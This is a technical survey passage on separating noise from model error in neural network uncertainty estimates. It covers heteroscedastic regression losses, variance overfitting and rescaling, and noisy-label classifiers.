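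These correlations don't prove that the noise estimate includes bias, because the split can link the two terms in other ways. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the link to arithmetic. Suppose four of five classifiers are certain that a picture shows a cat, while the fifth gives cat 90% and dog 10%. The average entropy is 0.065 and the disagreement term is 0.033, so two thirds of the uncertainty counts as noise, although all of it comes from one classifier. Disagreement becomes the larger term only when the fifth classifier gives dog more than about 37%.

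In an ensemble of very confident classifiers, more of the uncertainty will therefore appear to come from noise than from disagreement, whatever its real cause. The paper proves this limit for two classes and supports it with simulations for more. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in the experiments the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest, which had 41 million parameters. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share, so it depends partly on the ensemble's size. An ensemble of mean-variance networks has no such limit, since its means and variances can take any combination of values.

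Foitos and colleagues concluded from their age study that the two kinds of uncertainty are easier to separate in regression, but they trained their noise output on human disagreement rather than residuals, so errors in the predicted age never entered its target. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives similar evidence from a language model. Removing the model's separately trained noise output lowered the correlation for aleatoric uncertainty from 0.785 to 0.356 but left the epistemic correlation unchanged.

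Good labels for the noise did not make the epistemic estimate reliable either. When Foitos and colleagues tried their networks on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the ensembles' average error doubled from about 8 years to 16, but the epistemic estimate rose only slightly.

### Training the mean and variance separately

Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that a different training procedure can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It has three steps, the first two much like Nix and Weigend's:

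1. Train a network to predict only the mean, treating the noise as constant.
2. Freeze that network and train a second one to predict the squared residuals.
3. Hold the predicted variance fixed and train a Bayesian neural network. Its average prediction becomes the new mean, and the spread of its predictions is the epistemic estimate.

Steps 2 and 3 can then run again with the improved mean, and one repetition was usually enough. The square of zero-mean Gaussian noise follows a gamma distribution with mean σ², so step 2 uses the negative log-likelihood of that distribution as its loss. This made training more stable than the Gaussian loss did.

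They tested the procedure on simulations of materials being bent and stretched, with known noise. With 50 training sequences, the distance between the estimated and true noise was 0.021. Replacing the gamma loss with each of two alternatives gave 0.036 and 0.043. With 1,000 sequences, the three distances were 0.0067, 0.0099 and 0.0104. The procedure also estimated both the mean and the noise better than the same kind of Bayesian network trained on everything at once. These results are good evidence that careful training can reduce the confusion between noise and model error, at least when the network can learn the mean.

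The mathematical argument depends on the squared error of the predicted mean going to zero as the amount of data grows. If it doesn't, the squared residuals in step 2 still include that error, and no choice of loss can remove it. At the hard input, the second network would then learn a variance of 0.10, as an ordinary variance head would.

In Yi and Bessa's harder tests, both uncertainty estimates rose on images that differed from the training data, although the noise estimate should not have changed. They also used the APPA-REAL faces from the age study. Their noise estimates were closer to the human spread than those from joint training, with a distance of 13.5 compared with 20.4. But their 95% intervals contained the right value for only 55% of the faces, compared with 50% under joint training. The procedure makes the noise estimate more accurate by improving the mean, so it helps least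 on examples that the model cannot fit.

### When the extra variance is useful

*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) treats the same behaviour as an advantage. It studies agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. A model that is too small will be wrong in some situations however much data it sees, and planning with it there can ruin what the agent has learned. The agent therefore needs to know where the model is wrong, whether or not the cause is noise.

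They first trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 noiseless points from y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). The smaller networks could not fit the whole curve. Their predicted variance rose where they made errors, but the spread between networks' predictions did not, because the networks made similar errors.

The main experiment used Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. The agent imagined several steps ahead with its learned model and gave each planning length h a weight proportional to

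exp(−V_h / 0.1)

where V_h is the predicted variance summed over the h steps. For example, if one, two and three steps have summed variances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The agent would hardly use the third step at all.

With a model of only four hidden units, ordinary planning seriously hurt performance. The weighted version learned faster than an agent that did not plan and matched its final performance. Weighting by the spread between models worked about as well early on, but performance collapsed later in training, presumably as the models converged on the same errors. Changing the loss without weighting the plans did not solve the problem. Of the estimates compared, the sum of the predicted variance and the spread correlated most strongly with the model's true squared error over the course of training.

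Acrobot has no random transitions, so all of the predicted variance came from the model's errors. In an environment with random transitions, the same rule would also shorten planning wherever outcomes vary a lot, even where the model is as good as it could be. The experiment supports using predicted variance to judge how far off a prediction may be, but not to judge whether the model or randomness is the cause.

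### Error bars, data collection and abstention

Whether the predicted variance should include the model's errors depends on its use. It should include them when it sets the error bars around a new observation. Predictions typically miss by 0.32 at both the noisy input and the hard input, so a variance of 0.10 is right for both.

Even a correct variance can produce wrong intervals. At the hard input, new observations cluster 0.3 to one side of the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is Gaussian, 56% of them fall within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, rather than the expected 68%, and the 95% interval contains 99.9%. Someone who wants error bars for the true mean, such as a physicist measuring a constant, needs to exclude the noise, which leaves a squared error of zero at the noisy input and 0.09 at the hard one.

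The part of the error that could be removed is what matters for data collection. Predicted variance doesn't isolate this part, so it can be the same for an input with noisy labels and an input the model fits poorly. The spread of an ensemble may not distinguish them either, because it can be close to zero at both. Collecting several labels for the same input helps, because their variance estimates the noise without using the model. If the repeated labels have a variance of 0.01 and the model's average squared error on new labels for that input is 0.10, the remaining 0.09 is the model's own error.

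More data will not always remove that difference. The small networks that Abbas and colleagues trained already had plenty of noiseless examples but needed more capacity. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) use a single trained network to estimate how much a prediction varies because similar training examples are scarce and how much because their targets are noisy. Their method does not estimate the bias. More examples of that kind would help with scarcity, and cleaner labels or more informative inputs would help with noise.

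A system that abstains should usually go by the total expected error, since a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, almost all the methods did about equally well at choosing which images to leave unanswered, and few beat an ordinary classifier's own confidence. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) found bigger differences with a module that adds noise and epistemic estimates to an existing network. It measured how often a misclassified medical image got a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified one. On the GLV2 dataset, this happened 87% of the time with the noise estimate and 77% with the epistemic estimate. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the noise estimate scored 77% and the epistemic estimate 86%. The noise estimate came from a Gaussian likelihood, so it probably included some of the network's own errors.

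The cause of the uncertainty matters again once the system has abstained. In Xu and Fan's example of screening for eye disease, high aleatoric uncertainty suggests a blurred photograph that a clinic should take again, and high epistemic uncertainty suggests an unfamiliar pattern that a specialist should look at. If the network's own errors have inflated the noise estimate, the clinic may retake a sharp photograph, and the new one will be just as hard for the network to classify.

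## How training can neglect hard examples, and the proposed repairs

Loss attenuation, which gives less weight to examples with a high predicted variance, can stop a mean-variance network from learning hard examples. The effect comes from the slope of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted mean:

(μ − y) / σ²

The slope of squared error with respect to the predicted mean μ is proportional to μ − y, and the Gaussian negative log-likelihood divides this difference by the predicted variance. Seitzer and colleagues describe how the division can set off a feedback loop. The variance head learns a low variance for the examples the network happens to fit first and a high variance for the rest. Dividing by the variance then strengthens the training signal from the well-fitted examples and weakens it for the others, so the gap between them grows.

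Suppose the variance head has caught up with the errors, so that σ² equals the squared residual r². The example then pulls on the mean with strength r/r², which is 1/r:

| Residual | Pull under squared error | Pull under the Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Unlike squared error, which concentrates on the worst-fitted examples, the Gaussian loss concentrates on the best-fitted ones. It is still lowest when every predicted mean is right, but gradient descent may not reach that minimum if the examples that need fitting hardly affect its steps.

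### A sine wave and a sliding object

To show the problem in its simplest form, Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 evenly spaced points from y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with x running from 0 to 12. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. The network fitted all twelve waves within 10⁵ updates when trained with squared error, but still fitted them poorly after 10⁷ updates with the Gaussian loss. In runs of two million updates, none of the other optimiser settings they tried brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, ten times the best possible value.

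The network first learned roughly a straight line, with a predicted variance that matched the line's errors. About as many targets lie above such a line as below it, so their gradients cancel and the line stays where it is. The network then began to fit the waves, starting from the left. Where the fit is good, the predicted variance can fall to the noise variance of 0.0001. A flat line through the remaining waves has a mean squared error of about 0.08, so a well-fitted point can have up to 800 times the weight of an unfitted one. In the experiment, each unfitted point ended up with about 1/100,000 of the total weight, compared with 1/1,000 under equal weighting.

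The researchers found similar behaviour in a simple physics simulation, a less extreme case than a sine wave with almost no noise. An agent moves along a line and can push an object, and the network predicts how far the object will move in the next step. Trained with the Gaussian loss, the network predicted the easy steps very accurately and assigned a high variance to a long tail of hard ones. That tail contained the most important steps, the ones with non-trivial physical interactions, which were presumably mostly moments when the agent touched the object. A model that predicts those moments poorly is little use for planning a push.

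### Changing the weights with β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a small change to the loss, called β-NLL. It multiplies each example's Gaussian loss by σ²ᵝ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The slope for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ

For two examples with predicted variances of 0.01 and 1, the weights are:

| β | Weight at variance 0.01 | Weight at variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
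| 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0, this is the ordinary Gaussian loss. With β = 1, the predicted mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. The training code treats the multiplier as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss by changing a variance just to change the example's weight. Multiplying by a constant does not move the minimum, so the best variance at an input is still the expected squared residual.

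The table gives root mean squared errors on several tasks, so lower is better. The robot-arm task is to predict how an object moves as the arm picks it up, and the digit task is to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from a compressed code.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |
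| Handwritten digits | 0.237 | 0.151 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Indoor depth | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.378 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |

On the first three tasks, β = 0.5 removed the whole disadvantage of the Gaussian loss. It made little difference for depth, and it nearly doubled the error on the 308-example yacht dataset, one of twelve small tabular datasets in the study. Squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all twelve, β = 1 on nine, β = 0.5 on seven and the ordinary Gaussian loss on five.

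The effect on the predicted distributions was less consistent. With β = 0.5, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) rose from 18.7 to 24.7 on the robot arm but fell from −4.5 to −7.5 on indoor depth, even though the predicted means there had improved slightly.

The right β depends on why some examples have a high predicted variance. It should be low if their targets are noisy, since it makes sense to give those examples little weight, and high if they are hard but important. Seitzer and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the modeller and suggest starting at 0.5. But the modeller may not know which case applies, and can't tell from the predicted variance because it includes the network's own errors. A single β also applies to the whole dataset, which may contain both kinds of example.

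### Shielding the mean from the variance

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. Adding a variance head should not make the mean any less accurate than it would be in the same network trained without one. They call a network that meets this standard faithful, and they achieve it with two changes to training:

- They multiply the gradient for the mean by σ². This cancels the division and leaves μ − y.
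- They stop the variance head's gradient before it reaches the shared trunk. The head can use the trunk's features but cannot alter them.

The trunk and the mean head then receive exactly the updates that squared error would give them. This network and one trained with squared error therefore learn identical means if they start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order. β-NLL with β = 1 makes only the first change, so its variance head still influences the shared features.

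One of their tests used 498 noisy points in the middle of the input range and two isolated points, one on each side. The isolated points lay exactly on the true curve, so they were rare but not noisy. A network trained on squared error learned both. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, the network badly missed the point on the right, raised its variance there and never recovered. β = 0.5 did not completely fix this, but β = 1 and the faithful method did. (A later section covers what such neglect means for rare groups.)

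Ordinary Gaussian training matched the best accuracy on only one of eleven tabular datasets. In one of the worst cases, on data about ship engines with targets scaled to a variance of 1, its root mean squared error was 0.533, compared with 0.025 for training with squared error. Making only one of the two changes also gave worse results than squared error on most of the datasets, so the method needs both.

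The evidence on variances is weaker. The paper reports that the faithful method had the best or tied for best log-likelihood on all eleven datasets, but that comparison leaves out any network whose mean was significantly worse than when training with squared error. On the Boston housing data, for example, the faithful network had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 and the ordinary one −2.0. A value as low as −17.4 usually means that many variances are far too small.

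The faithful method also can't improve on the mean learned with squared error, because it doesn't give noisy examples less weight. Doing so can make the mean more accurate when noise varies between examples. On one dataset about switching off genes with the CRISPR-Cas13 system, β = 0.5 had an error of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the faithful method.

Stirn and colleagues also used their networks to separate noise from the model's own errors where repeated measurements exist. They trained one network on the raw measurements and another on averages of the repeats, then subtracted the second network's variance from the first's. Errors that both networks make roughly cancel, so the remainder is mostly noise. When they tested this on images of digits with an added patch of noise, rotated by a different angle for each digit, the subtraction recovered the patches.

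### Describing the Gaussian differently

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Gaussian loss but change what the network outputs. Instead of a mean and a variance, it outputs the two natural parameters of the Gaussian:

η₁ = μ / σ² and η₂ = −1 / (2σ²)

The loss has the same value as before, but its slopes are now

- for η₁: μ − y
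- for η₂: (μ² + σ²) − y²

Neither slope is divided by the variance. If the prediction is 1 too high, the slope for η₁ is 1 whatever the variance. In the usual form, the slope for μ would be 100 at a variance of 0.01 and 1 at a variance of 1. Since μ = η₁σ², a given change in η₁ also moves the mean further where the variance is high, which helps poorly fitted examples. η₂ must be negative, and *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) ensures this by setting η₂ = −½eᶻ, where z is the network's raw output, so an output of 0 gives a variance of 1.

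A test in particle physics suggests that natural parameters do not always help. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained networks to predict scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate how often a collision has a given outcome. On data without noise, the ordinary Gaussian loss gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then natural parameters. With 5% noise everywhere, the ordinary Gaussian loss and the natural-parameter version did about equally well, and both did better than squared error. Bahl and colleagues suggest that natural parameters may help only when the noise varies between inputs.

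The result without noise also fits poorly with the feedback-loop account. With no noise in the data, all of the predicted variance reflects the network's own errors, so the Gaussian loss was giving less weight to examples that were hard rather than noisy. It still produced better mean predictions than squared error.

### Priors on the variance

In *Variational Variance* (2020), Andrew Stirn and David Knowles have the network predict a distribution over the precision, 1/σ², rather than a single value. Training penalizes differences between this distribution and a prior. A well-chosen prior discourages both variances near zero, which make training unstable, and very large variances, which start the feedback loop. Averaging over the possible precisions turns the Gaussian into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, so a wrong variance raises the loss less.

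Seitzer and colleagues compared four versions of this method with β-NLL. On the robot arm, three of the four had higher average log-likelihoods, about 29 versus 24.7 for β-NLL with β = 0.5, but their errors were 23% to 33% larger. The method did relatively well on small datasets, where a prior helps most. On the yacht data, the best version had an error of 0.65, compared with 1.22 for the ordinary Gaussian loss. It is harder to implement, and some versions take about twice as long to train.

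### Variance overfitting

A large network can also make the opposite error and predict too little variance. If it is flexible enough to fit every training target exactly, including the noise, its training residuals shrink towards zero. The variance that minimises the loss shrinks with them, and the loss has no lower limit because ½ log σ² keeps falling. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call this "variance overfitting" in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*.

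New data show the damage. Suppose that the training residuals have fallen to 0.001 and the predicted variance to 0.000001, while typical residuals on new data are 0.1. The loss on a typical new example is

½ log(0.000001) + 0.01 / 0.000002 = −6.9 + 5,000 ≈ 4,993

With the right variance of 0.01, it would be −1.8. The predicted mean is the same in both cases.

One remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights to keep the predicted functions smooth. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied what happens when the mean and the variance come from separate networks, each with its own penalty. They found five typical outcomes:

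| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Flat | Flat |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the variance | Flat | Absorbs the errors of the flat mean |
| Too weak on the mean | Passes through the training targets | Near zero |
| Enough on the mean, too weak on the variance | Does not overfit | Matches each training residual separately |
| Well balanced | Follows the data | Follows the size of the errors |

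In the second row, the network has in effect treated the whole dataset as noise. Even a tiny penalty on the mean can cause this if the variance network is flexible. The change from a flat mean to an overfitted one was often abrupt, so a small adjustment to the penalties could move a network from one failure to the other.

To check that this did not depend on a particular architecture, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, analysed those with methods from statistical physics, and found a similar pattern. Their equations also imply that the effective penalty on bends in the curve is inversely proportional to how common an input is, so it is ten times stronger for inputs that are ten times rarer. Regularisation can therefore lead to a poor fit on rare examples even if training runs perfectly.

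Finding the right balance normally means searching over both penalties. The loss gives weight ρ to the Gaussian NLL and 1 − ρ to the penalties, with a share γ of the penalty weight applied to the mean network. The analysis suggests that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the well-balanced region, so searching along that line is enough. With 20 candidate values for each setting, this requires training 20 models instead of 400.

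Models chosen this way mostly did better than β-NLL in their tests, but the comparison may be unfair to β-NLL. On the yacht data, with targets scaled to a variance of 1, β-NLL had a mean squared error of 340, whereas always predicting the average would give about 1. Stirn and colleagues got about 0.0005 with β-NLL on the same data and scale, so the error of 340 probably came from how the networks were trained rather than from the loss. The chosen models also had a mean squared error of 1.22 on the Boston housing data, so the search does not always find a good fit.

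Jordahn and colleagues object that searches like this often take too much computation for large models. They also point out that very large networks can keep improving on new data after fitting the training data perfectly, so regularising the mean to prevent a perfect fit may be the wrong remedy.

### Rescaling the variances

A simpler remedy for variance overfitting is to multiply every predicted variance by one number, chosen on held-out data. The number that minimises the Gaussian loss is the average, over the held-out examples, of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose a network predicts a variance of 0.0001 for quiet examples and 0.0004 for noisy ones, but the mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. The ratio is 100 in both groups, so multiplying by 100 corrects both predictions.

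Rescaling only works if the variances are in the right proportion, and Jordahn and colleagues found that they often were, even after shrinking almost to zero. On UTKFace, the age-estimation dataset, rescaling reduced the NLL of an ordinary Gaussian network from 27.4 to 3.37. On QM9, a collection of small molecules with calculated properties, it reduced the NLL for one orbital energy from 281 to −1.94.

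They also found that the means were generally good. They had trained each network until its mean stopped improving on the held-out data, regardless of its variances. On four of the ten QM9 properties, all of them energies of the whole molecule, networks trained with the Gaussian loss had an average absolute error 4% to 7% larger than those trained with squared error. On the other six, their error was smaller or within 1%. The gap was much wider on the sliding-object task, where the Gaussian loss led to a root mean squared error almost three times as large.

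Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly keep the version of the network with the best NLL on validation data. Once variance overfitting begins, that score can get worse while the mean is still improving. The version they keep then has a poor mean, which looks like a failure of optimisation.

### Fitting the variance after the mean

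If a mean can be trained to convergence and its variances corrected later, the variance may not need to be part of the main training at all. Jordahn and colleagues tested this with a method close to the second phase of Nix and Weigend's procedure from 1994. They train a network on squared error alone and freeze it. They then run held-out examples through it, record the features z at each layer l, and fit a small linear variance head to each layer:

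σ²ₗ(x) = softplus(wₗ · zₗ(x))

Here wₗ is a list of weights, one for each feature, learned with the Gaussian loss. The final prediction is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one per layer. They all share the frozen network's mean, so the mixture's variance is the average of theirs. The held-out residuals have not shrunk to zero, so the heads can learn the total expected error from them.

Using several layers is meant to deal with representation collapse, in which a network discards information that it does not need for predicting the mean. Suppose the mean depends only on one input, x₁, and the size of the noise only on another, x₂. Keeping x₂ does not help a network reduce its squared error, so the last layer may no longer contain it. A variance head on that layer could not then tell which examples are noisier. Earlier layers are more likely to have kept the information.

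Last-layer features usually gave worse variances than those from the middle of the network, but true collapse seems to have been uncommon. When the researchers replaced the linear head on the last layer with a small neural network, its best results caught up completely on 10 of 13 prediction targets and partly on another. In those cases the last layer still contained the information, but in a form that a linear head could not use. The small networks needed about a hundred times as many parameters and failed badly if their regularisation was wrong, so linear heads on several layers remained the more practical choice.

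The table compares the NLL (lower is better) of this method with that of methods that train the mean and variance together. All of the jointly trained networks have had their variances rescaled.

| Prediction target | Gaussian loss | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, energy at absolute zero | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| QM9, highest occupied orbital | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
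| QM9, polarisability | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| UTKFace, age | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California Housing, price | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |

Fitting the variance after the mean gave the lowest NLL on nine of the ten QM9 properties, although the margin was often small. The exception was polarisability. Squared error had produced unusually poor means for that property in this experiment, and the method keeps the mean it starts from. The faithful method did badly throughout QM9. Its variance head uses a last layer trained only for the mean, so it can suffer from the same problem as a linear head fitted to that layer afterwards.

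On California Housing, β-NLL was clearly better. The networks stopped improving very early, before they could fit the training data closely, so their variances had barely shrunk and there was little overfitting to correct. The Gaussian loss also gave a lower average error in price than squared error, 0.291 against 0.308. One would expect this if some prices are much noisier than others and giving the noisier ones less weight helps.

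The method needs little held-out data. For the QM9 internal energy, 200 molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for it to beat the jointly trained networks. This result is for a single property, and the linear heads for single layers were much more sensitive to the amount of data than the mixture was.

The researchers also applied the method to UMA and AllScAIP, two large models that predict the energies of molecules and had already been trained on 100 million examples from the OMol25 dataset. Retraining them with a variance head would have taken too much compute. Using 10,000 held-out molecules, the researchers added heads that reduced the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP, compared with a single variance for all molecules. For both models, the geometric mean of the probability density at the true energies was about five times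 as high. Calibration error also fell, from 0.209 to 0.133 for UMA and from 0.186 to 0.053 for AllScAIP. These results show that the method works on large models, but not whether joint training would have neglected hard molecules.

### How serious the neglect is

The sine experiment is good evidence that the feedback loop can stop a network from learning. Training ran for 10⁷ updates, so stopping too early can't explain the failure, which appeared across many optimiser settings. Rescaling the predicted variance would not have helped, because the predicted mean was wrong.

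The sliding-object result is more open to the objection from Jordahn and colleagues, because Seitzer and colleagues did keep the networks with the best validation log-likelihood. But they used the same rule for β-NLL, which had a third of the error of the ordinary Gaussian loss. The rule could explain this difference only if it harmed the results for the Gaussian loss more than those for β-NLL. Repeating the task with networks selected by the accuracy of their means would show how much of the gap remains.

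Part of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the networks. Jordahn and colleagues study networks that can fit every training target. Once such a network has fitted them all, no training example has a large residual, so the loop cannot cause any to be neglected. A smaller network has to leave some examples poorly fitted, and the loss determines which ones.

The weights can also differ more when the data have less noise. In the sine data, the noise variance was 0.0001, so the weights could differ by a factor of 800. Among faces with a noise variance of 16 squared years, a well-fitted face would have less than four times the weight of one with an expected squared error of 60. The loop should therefore be most dangerous in simulations and other data with very little noise, though the results of Bahl and colleagues show that it isn't inevitable even there.

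The two groups also measured accuracy differently. Jordahn and colleagues report average absolute error, which is not very sensitive to a few neglected examples. If 99% of the errors are 1 and the other 1% are 10, the average absolute error is only 9% higher than if every error were 1, while the root mean squared error is 41% higher. The small differences on QM9 therefore rule out widespread neglect, but some molecules could still have been fitted much worse than under squared error.

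A direct test is to train the same network once with the Gaussian loss and once with squared error, each time until the mean stops improving, and compare the two on the held-out examples with the highest predicted variance. If the network trained with squared error is clearly more accurate on those examples, the other network could have learned more about them than it did with the Gaussian loss. Raising β or fitting the variance afterwards should then help. If the two are equally inaccurate, reweighting the examples is unlikely to help, and the remaining error could come from noise or from a limitation that both networks share.

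## Label noise that varies between examples in classification

A regression network needs a second output for noise because a predicted mean contains no information about spread, whereas a classifier's probabilities already do. If a classifier gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, it has also predicted how much the labels of similar photographs should vary. With cat coded as 1 and dog as 0, a label that is "cat" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here. Kendall and Gal added a noise term to classifiers anyway, but they call such models "peculiar" because every classification task already has uncertainty that depends on the input. The extra term is therefore useful only if it improves training or helps explain where the 30% comes from.

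Label noise means labels that differ from the true class. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) lists three common kinds. With symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With asymmetric noise, that chance depends on the true class, and with instance-dependent noise, it depends on the individual example. Instance-dependent noise is the classification counterpart of heteroscedastic noise.

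*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from wildfire forecasting in Greece. The dataset labels a place "low danger" if no fire occurred there. That label is usually right in winter but often wrong on hot summer days, when the danger can be high even if no fire starts.

### Random noise on the class scores

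The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Kendall and Gal's version works as follows:

1. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score.
2. For each class, the computer draws a random score from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.
3. Softmax turns the random scores into probabilities.
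4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and averages the probabilities.
5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the observed label.

Only the last layer has to handle the random draws, so they add little computing time.

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the mean score is 3 for cat and 0 for dog. Without noise, the probability of cat is 0.95. If noise is added and three draws of the difference are 7, 3 and −1, the probabilities are 0.999, 0.953 and 0.269, which average 0.74. The draws still average 3, but the probability curve is nearly flat above that point, so the high draw raises the probability by only 0.05 while the low one lowers it by 0.68.

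For many draws, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, use a standard approximation. If the difference has mean m and variance v,

average probability ≈ 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

With m = 3, this gives:

| Variance of the difference | Probability of cat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
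| 100 | 0.62 |

With two classes, more noise moves the predicted probability towards one half but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same. Noise can also change the predicted class when there are three or more classes with unequal noise variances.

An ordinary classifier can also output 0.75, by predicting a score difference of 1.1 with no noise, so the noise term doesn't let a flexible network express any new probabilities. It does change how the network learns. If the photograph is labeled "dog", the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.75 for the ordinary classifier, but only about 0.3 for the one with a mean difference of 3 and a variance of 16. The contradictory label therefore has less influence on the mean scores, much like loss attenuation in regression.

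Kendall and Gal tested this on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The noise term raised this score from 67.1% to 67.4% on street scenes and from 36.5% to 37.1% on indoor photographs.

The street-scene network, unlike the depth network, became more uncertain on unfamiliar data. Its average aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264 when it was given indoor photographs. The entropy depends on both the mean scores and the noise, so we can't tell from this rise which of the two changed.

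### Softmax as a stand-in for picking the highest score

*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) gave the noise term a firmer theoretical basis, taken from economists' models of how people choose between options. Each class has a fixed score plus random noise, and the label is the class with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, is independent, and has the same scale for every class and input, the probability that a class has the highest total is exactly its softmax probability.

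An ordinary classifier thus already assumes noise of constant size in its scores. Collier and colleagues let the size vary with the class and the input. The class probabilities then have no exact formula, so Collier and colleagues estimate them from random draws. Picking the highest score also gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since a small change in a score rarely changes which class scores highest. They therefore divide the scores by a temperature τ and apply softmax instead.

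Take noisy scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Picking the highest gives the first class a probability of 1. Softmax gives it 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. A low temperature is close to the assumed process but makes the gradients vary a great deal from draw to draw. A high temperature gives steadier gradients for a less faithful version of the process. Kendall and Gal's method is the special case with Gaussian noise and τ = 1. (This temperature acts during training, unlike the one in a later section that corrects a finished classifier's confidence.)

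The temperature mattered a great deal. The table gives, in percent, average accuracy for ImageNet-21k (21,843 classes) and intersection over union on validation images for two segmentation datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Noise term, τ = 1 | Noise term, tuned τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 45.9 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | 84.89 | 84.55 | 85.89 |
| Cityscapes | 74.24 | 74.22 | 75.32 |

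At τ = 1, the noise term did not help on any of the three datasets. Some of the gain with a tuned temperature may come from having another setting to tune. On ImageNet-21k, tuning the temperature of the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy to 46.3%, a rise almost half as large as the full improvement.

Collier and colleagues also corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10. They left four classes alone and changed between 10% and 60% of the labels in the other six. Accuracy against the original labels was 85.9% with a tuned temperature and 85.3% with τ = 1. The noise was asymmetric, with an error rate that depended only on the class, so the test could not show whether the method finds the noisy images within a class.

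The method also helped when they added noise at a constant rate, and even when they added none. They suggest that the original datasets may contain ambiguous or hard-to-label images. The noise term might instead help training for reasons unrelated to label noise. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the predicted variances are correct.

### Correlated noise between similar classes

An annotator who mislabels a photograph of one dog breed is more likely to choose another breed than to choose "elephant". Independent noise on each class's score cannot represent this. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) has the network predict covariances between the scores as well as their variances.

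For two classes, the variance of the difference between the scores is

variance of score 1 + variance of score 2 − 2 × covariance

If both variances are 4, the variance of the difference is 8 when the covariance is zero, 12 when it is −2 and 4 when it is 2. The two classes are more likely to swap places in the ranking when their covariance is negative, and tend to rise and fall together relative to the other classes when it is positive.

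The researchers averaged the predicted covariances over 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Of about 500,000 possible pairs of classes, the ten with the largest covariances, positive or negative, were all pairs that people could easily confuse or that often appear together, such as partridge and ruffed grouse, screen and monitor, tape player and cassette player, and tennis ball and racket. The network learned these relationships from the standard labels alone, without a list of similar classes. This is good evidence that the noise term captures which classes get confused on average, but not that it identifies the individual images on which people disagree.

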